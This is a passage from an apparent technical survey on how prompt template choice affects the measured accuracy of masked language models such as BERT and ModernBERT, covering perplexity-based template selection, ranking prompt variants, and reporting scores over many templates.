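Clavié and colleagues also trained two other masked models the same way. RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, reached 33.1% on MMLU. GTE-en-MLM-Large, which has a modern design but was trained on less varied text, reached 36.7%. ModernBERT-Large scored 10.0 points higher than RoBERTa-Large and 6.4 points higher than GTE-en-MLM-Large. The gap was wider on recognising sentences about harmful reactions to drugs, where RoBERTa-Large scored 16.2, GTE-en-MLM-Large 20.3 and ModernBERT-Large 53.3.

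Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) conclude in *TIL*, a blog post about the model, that large and varied training text matters most and network design matters less. They argue that GTE resembles ModernBERT in design but scores well below it, and only a little above RoBERTa. Their conclusion is reasonable, but three models are too few to separate the effects of training text and design, since no two of them differ in only one respect.

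All three models received the same training on 20 million examples, so the ten-point gap between RoBERTa and ModernBERT must come from differences between the models before that training. The examples therefore don't account for the whole score. Final accuracy doesn't show whether ModernBERT could already answer more of the questions or was better at learning from the examples.

The difference between RoBERTa-Large's 33.1% and its 22% to 24% in Ok and Lee's experiments can't be credited to instruction training, because the tests are too different. Ok and Lee supplied a passage containing the information needed, while most MMLU questions require knowledge the model must already have, and the prompts also differed. Clavié and colleagues did not report the same models' MMLU scores before the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

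Even with that measurement, 43.1% would be the score of ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, whose weights differ from those of ModernBERT-Large. Another kind of instruction training led to a much lower score. In *dLLM*, Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) trained the same ModernBERT-Large on conversations and longer answers to make a small diffusion chatbot, which scored 29.6% on MMLU, only a little above chance. The two teams ran the test differently, which could account for some of the gap. Still, anyone who saw only the chatbot's score would think that ModernBERT-Large knew very little.

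### The wording of the test prompt

Clavié and colleagues trained their model with many prompt wordings but tested it with only a simple one. The MMLU prompt consists of an instruction to read the question and select the right answer from the list, followed by the question, the four lettered choices and the blank. They expected varied training wordings to help the model generalise, which is plausible, but they did not report how the score changes with the test wording. The example prompt in their blog post has shorter instructions than the one in the paper, and they do not give separate scores for the two. They also list "better, more diverse templating" as future work in the post.

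It is therefore unclear whether instruction training made ModernBERT less sensitive to templates. Using letters as label words avoids the choice between "good" and "great", although a model can still be biased towards one letter. Stable scores would not by themselves show that the model follows the instructions, since misleading instructions can also leave a model's scores unchanged. A useful experiment would test ModernBERT before and after instruction training, with the same changes to the instructions, the order of the parts and the letter of the correct option.

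Instruction data can also affect a model that has had no separate instruction training. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained new masked models on text that included 2.5% instruction data, and these models could handle lettered options without further training. They tested one model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks at several points during its training on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. Its accuracy kept rising when the prompt contained five solved examples, but levelled off when they gave each saved version instruction training before testing it. Part of the later rise in the five-example scores may therefore have come from growing familiarity with the format.

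Park and colleagues hypothesise that the mixture of training data changes a model's apparent zero-shot performance but has little effect on its underlying knowledge of language. In early experiments, changing the mixture during training hardly affected results after fine-tuning, which fits the claim about underlying knowledge. They did not report zero-shot scores for those mixtures, so the claim about zero-shot performance is still untested. If that claim is right, a new masked model could beat BERT on a multiple-choice prompt mainly because its training text contained more multiple-choice questions.

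## Choosing templates without labels and reporting results over many

Anyone who uses a masked model without labelled data has to pick a template with no accuracy scores to guide the choice. Perez and colleagues' experiments on prompt selection showed that a few labels don't help much. Two methods designed for masked models try to judge templates using only unlabelled text. An evaluator can also test many templates and report how the scores vary, rather than rely on one.

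### Ranking templates by perplexity

Lu and colleagues, who ran the Chinese shopping-review experiment, proposed choosing the template with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose filled-in text surprises the model least. They too assume that templates work better when they resemble the training text. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | all the other tokens))

The usual definition uses only the tokens before xᵢ, which suits left-to-right models. If the model predicted every token with certainty, the perplexity would be 1. The method works like this:

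1. Put a review into a template and fill the blank with each label word in turn, giving "Very pleased. Such a bad movie!" and "Not pleased. Such a bad movie!"
2. Average the perplexities of the filled-in texts. Nobody needs to know which label word is right.
3. Do the same for every other template, and keep the one with the lowest average.
4. Put [MASK] back into that template and classify the review as usual.

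Reviews in the same dataset can end up with different templates, because the procedure runs separately for each one.

In a pilot study by Lu and colleagues with four templates, the template with the lowest perplexity was the most accurate on three of four Chinese sentiment datasets and the second most accurate on the fourth. On the shopping reviews, perplexity was 14.07 for the template with "pleased", 18.45 for "good" and 28.56 for the nonsensical "black". They also observe that a given template is more accurate on datasets where its perplexity is lower. This second pattern is weak support for using perplexity to choose between templates, since some datasets may be easier than others.

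The main test covered eight Chinese datasets and compared the method with picking a template at random for each text. The table shows average accuracy.

| Templates | Model | Random template | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | BERT | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Handwritten | RoBERTa | 52.4 | 61.7 |
| Generated automatically | BERT | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Generated automatically | RoBERTa | 48.8 | 55.4 |

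A nine-point gain without labels is substantial. On three English datasets, though, the average gain was less than two points for either model, and RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 fell slightly. The method also helped less with the automatically generated templates, many of which differed only in punctuation and had similar perplexities.

Lu and colleagues counted how often RoBERTa's perplexity picked each of seven handwritten sentiment templates. It picked the most accurate one about 10% of the time and the second most accurate about 60% of the time. A random choice would pick each 14% of the time, so the method is bad at finding the best template but good at finding one of the top two. It almost never picked "[MASK] good." or "[MASK] ok.", which were nearly useless. Its main benefit seems to be avoiding bad templates. That may partly explain why Leidinger and colleagues, who compared mostly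 sensible prompts on left-to-right models, found that perplexity did not generally predict accuracy.

Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity. When Lu and colleagues put a string of nonsense in front of a short message, the perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85, probably in part because the nonsense was repetitive and so easy to predict. They therefore kept their templates to similar lengths. The method would be unreliable for comparing a template as short as "Just ___!" with one as long as "In summary, the restaurant is ___."

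A selection method can only choose from templates that someone has written. On a dataset of app descriptions, the perplexity method scored 55.88%, while a rival method scored 75.29% with "This is a [MASK] app.", a template chosen using labels. Lu and colleagues' own templates for that dataset were generic, such as "This belongs to [MASK]".

### Generating and ranking variants of one prompt

*Zero-shot Approach to Overcome Perturbation Sensitivity of Prompts* (Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li, 2023) starts from a single prompt and uses BERT to help generate alternatives. Given "The sentence was [MASK]." with the label words "great" and "terrible", the method places the template before or after the review and optionally joins the two with "because" or "so". It also masks the template's words one at a time, with an unlabelled sentence attached for context, and takes BERT's 30 most probable replacements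 that are the same part of speech, producing variants such as "The sentence sounded [MASK]."

To rank the variants, the method finds unlabelled sentences that contain a label word, such as "battery life was great". Replacing "great" with a synonym should leave the predicted class unchanged, and replacing it with "terrible" or one of its synonyms should reverse it. Each sentence provides six tests of each kind, and a prompt's score is the number of tests it passes. The method then classifies with the highest-scoring prompt, or averages the probabilities from the top few, weighted by their scores.

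A prompt that made BERT call everything positive would pass all the synonym tests and fail all the reversals, so it would get half the points. The ranking therefore penalises prompts that strongly favour one label word. Some of the ranking's benefit may come from avoiding biased prompts that calibration could have corrected. The tests check only whether the answer changes, so a prompt that got every answer backwards would get every point. They also depend on words like "great", which a review complaining about a slow plot may not contain.

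Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two sets of film reviews and on CR, a set of customer reviews. The table shows accuracy with each starting prompt and with the variant the method ranked first.

| Model | Prompt | SST-2 | MR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | "It was ___." | 62.3 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| BERT-base | Top variant of "It was" | 67.5 | 58.9 | 73.4 |
| BERT-base | "The sentence was ___." | 63.2 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
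| BERT-base | Top variant of "The sentence was" | 72.2 | 68.2 | 75.1 |
| BERT-large | "It was ___." | 61.2 | 57.9 | 72.6 |
| BERT-large | Top variant of "It was" | 74.1 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| BERT-large | "The sentence was ___." | 54.1 | 54.4 | 56.6 |
| BERT-large | Top variant of "The sentence was" | 74.7 | 70.3 | 80.5 |

The gains are largest for BERT-large with "The sentence was", which initially scored below the majority baseline of 63.8% on CR. Anyone who tested only the two starting prompts would have concluded that BERT-large was no better than BERT-base at judging sentiment. With the top variants of "The sentence was", BERT-large outperforms BERT-base on all three datasets.

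The method did not reliably improve on "It was" for CR. BERT-base's accuracy fell by 1.5 points and BERT-large's rose by half a point, while averaging the top three or five prompts lowered accuracy for both. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that "It was" is hard to vary because it is short and has no concrete word to replace. The method ranked "It was" fourth for both models, so it rated a good prompt highly but did not select it as the best one.

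On SST-2, BERT-base was generally more accurate with higher-ranked prompts. But the results don't include the average accuracy of the unranked variants, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from ranking the prompts and how much from generating them. The ranking can also be fragile. When the tests used only the two label words, without synonyms, BERT-base's accuracy on SST-2 with the top variant fell from 72.2% to 62.8%, slightly below its accuracy with the starting prompt. BERT-large's accuracy fell by only about one point.

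For film reviews, BERT-base's top-ranked prompt was "Every sentence was [MASK].", placed after the review, although it reads oddly after a single sentence. BERT-large's was "The sentence sounded [MASK] because", placed before the review. A prompt that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another, even within the BERT family.

### Mean, best, worst and spread

Both methods produce a single score, which doesn't show how much the result depended on the template. Reporting scores over a stated set of templates makes that variation visible. Suppose two models get these accuracies with the same five templates (invented figures).

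| Template | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 2 | 72 | 71 |
| 3 | 74 | 78 |
| 4 | 75 | 80 |
| 5 | 76 | 84 |
| Mean | 73.4 | 73.0 |
| Best | 76 | 84 |
| Worst | 70 | 52 |
| Range | 6 | 32 |

An evaluator using only template 1 would report that A leads by 18 points, while one using only template 5 would report that B leads by 8.

The mean estimates how well a model would do with a template drawn at random from the set. A's mean is higher, but only by 0.4 points. Someone who can find the best template for each model and keep using it should compare the best scores and choose B. The worst score matters more to someone who can't check which template works and for whom a bad result would be a serious problem, and that person should choose A. The spread, given as the range or standard deviation, indicates how far to trust a result from one template. A's score would be within four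 points of its mean with any template in the set, but B's could be 21 points away from its mean.

These measures all depend on which templates are in the set. If the evaluator had left out template 1 as too awkward, B's mean would be 78.3 and A's 74.3. Adding near-copies of template 1 would instead favor A. Best and worst scores also become more extreme as the set grows, so it is unfair to compare one model's best of five with another's best of fifty. A report of any of these figures therefore needs to list the templates and explain how the evaluator chose them.

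### Proposals for multi-prompt evaluation

Researchers have developed these ideas mostly for left-to-right models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models, including some from the T5 family, on 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions and removed the poor paraphrases by hand, which left about 175 to 240 per task.

Kendall's W measures how well templates agree on the ranking of models. It is 1 when every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have little in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates put most pairs of models in opposite orders. This is less surprising given that 200 templates make nearly 20,000 pairs and each score came from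 only 100 questions. Answers to the harder tasks also had to match exactly to count as correct, which may have added to the variation.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the measure should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. They recommend the average across templates for developers presenting a new general-purpose model, and the maximum for someone building a particular application, who can use one template for every user's input. The choice can make a large difference. On the rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum accuracy, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

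For platforms that handle many tasks, they propose a combined score,

combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean))

with accuracies written as fractions. In the invented example, A gets 0.76 × 0.974 = 0.740 and B gets 0.84 × 0.890 = 0.748, so B comes out slightly ahead despite its much wider spread. The formula is one reasonable compromise between the best score and the mean, but a single number of this kind hides the disagreement between them.

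Luck can also inflate the best template's score, as it may have in Perez and colleagues' experiment. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, each template's score has a standard error of 4.6 points. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the best template on new examples.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested whether one template could work well for several models. They gave 21 left-to-right models four classification tasks, mostly with two or four solved examples in the input. For each pair of models, they took each model's ten best templates out of 30 and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs, so two models rarely shared seven or more of their top ten. Two random lists would score about 0.2. Overlap was often low even between models of the same family.

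They conclude that comparisons are reliable only if researchers combine results over several templates or use the best template for each model and method. They also tested ensembles that average the class probabilities from five randomly chosen templates. On SST-2 with two solved examples, the accuracy of Llama 2 70B rose from 83% with single templates to 95% with ensembles, and the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five templates.

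An ensemble needs no labels, so it is a practical alternative to selecting a template. But its 95% score measures how well the model does when someone runs it five times per text and combines the answers. A user with one template would still average 83%.

### Estimating many scores from a few tests

Running every question through every template is expensive for large models. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost by testing only a small sample of the combinations. Their method, PromptEval, spreads the sample evenly over templates and questions, then fits a model borrowed from educational testing. In its simplest form,

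p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ is how helpful template i is and βⱼ is how difficult question j is. More elaborate versions estimate θᵢ from features of the template's wording, so that similar templates inform each other's estimates. A template's estimated score combines its observed results with predictions for the untested questions.

Suppose a test has 100 templates and a budget of 200 answers. Each template then gets two questions, and its raw accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval estimates each template's accuracy better because it accounts for how hard those two questions were, based on the results with other templates.

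Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against full results for 15 models on MMLU with 100 templates. They report accurate estimates of the distribution of scores using as much computation as two single-template evaluations, instead of 100. Estimates of the median could be accurate with as few as 200 answers per subject, less than 1% of the total. Estimating the scores of the best and worst templates took more data.

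Maia Polo and colleagues take the median of the distribution as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a beginner would get. This interpretation assumes that experts and beginners write templates like those in the set. The templates for MMLU differed mostly in formatting, such as the separators used, which may have little to do with how a beginner would phrase a question. They acknowledge that choosing the set of templates is now the main difficulty.

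In the full MMLU results, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged around 10 points within a subject but was much smaller when scores were averaged over all subjects, much as BERT's average recall hid differences between relations. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first overall with every template. In a separate experiment, a model judged the answers of four other models under varied instructions, and their ranking changed with 36% of the instruction templates.

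Someone testing BERT has less need for this method, because the model is small enough to run on a hundred templates in full. For masked models, writing a hundred templates that people might use is harder than running them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are less sensitive in some respects. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and found lower sensitivity in larger models, in instruction-trained models and when the prompt included solved examples. They measured how much the combined influence of groups of words on a model's output changed with the template. Most of these influences changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same, so similar accuracy on two templates doesn't mean that the model processes them alike.

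Predicting which wording will work is still difficult. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, generated nine rewordings for each of 11,469 questions and tested methods for predicting whether a model would answer each version correctly. Llama 3.1, when prompted to make this prediction, predicted a correct answer almost every time. A BERT classifier trained on labelled results made correct predictions about 66% of the time on trivia questions. Part of that accuracy may come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't help in choosing between two wordings of the same question.

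The most closely related recent evidence comes from embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for searching, sorting and comparing them. Several use the same kind of network as BERT. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models on 11 tasks with about 40 instructions each. The default instruction on a public leaderboard gave some models unusually low scores and others unusually high ones. When bge-large used its best instruction for each task while the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six could come first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst.

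Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present that last result as an upper limit on manipulation, since nobody submitting a model to the leaderboard controls the other models' instructions. They also note that a developer can gain up to 10 percentage points by trying a few instructions, using almost no resources. Trying them does take little computation, but the developer needs labelled examples to know which instruction scored best.

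*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports results for 15 models on summarising legal texts with three versions of the prompt. The average Kendall's τ between rankings was 0.683, which means that two prompts put about 84% of model pairs in the same order on average. Most changes were among mid-range models with similar scores, and the paper recommends reading the rankings as broad tiers. More specific prompts raised scores for all models, so a vague prompt would understate what they can do. Tiers allow for small changes in order, but they don't correct scores that are too low for every model.

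### Users choose their prompts

One objection to averaging over templates is that people don't choose prompts at random. They write something sensible, look at a few results and change the wording if it fails. They may discard a template on which a model scores 52%, and including it in the average would then penalise the model for a prompt nobody would use. On this view, B is the better model in the invented example, and its low score with template 1 hardly matters.

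The objection is strong when users can tell that a template has failed. A company with a few hundred labelled reviews would notice an accuracy of 52%. Someone who chose a masked model because they had no labels might not, especially if most of the answers looked plausible. The maximum score across templates would be too optimistic for this user, who can't identify the best template either.

The accuracy a user without labels could expect would be better estimated by applying a realistic selection procedure and reporting the accuracy of whichever template it picks. In the invented example, a method that picked template 4 half the time and templates 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each would give an expected accuracy of 74.0% for A and 77.3% for B. Lu and colleagues' comparison with random templates is already close to this. The result would still depend on the set of candidate templates.
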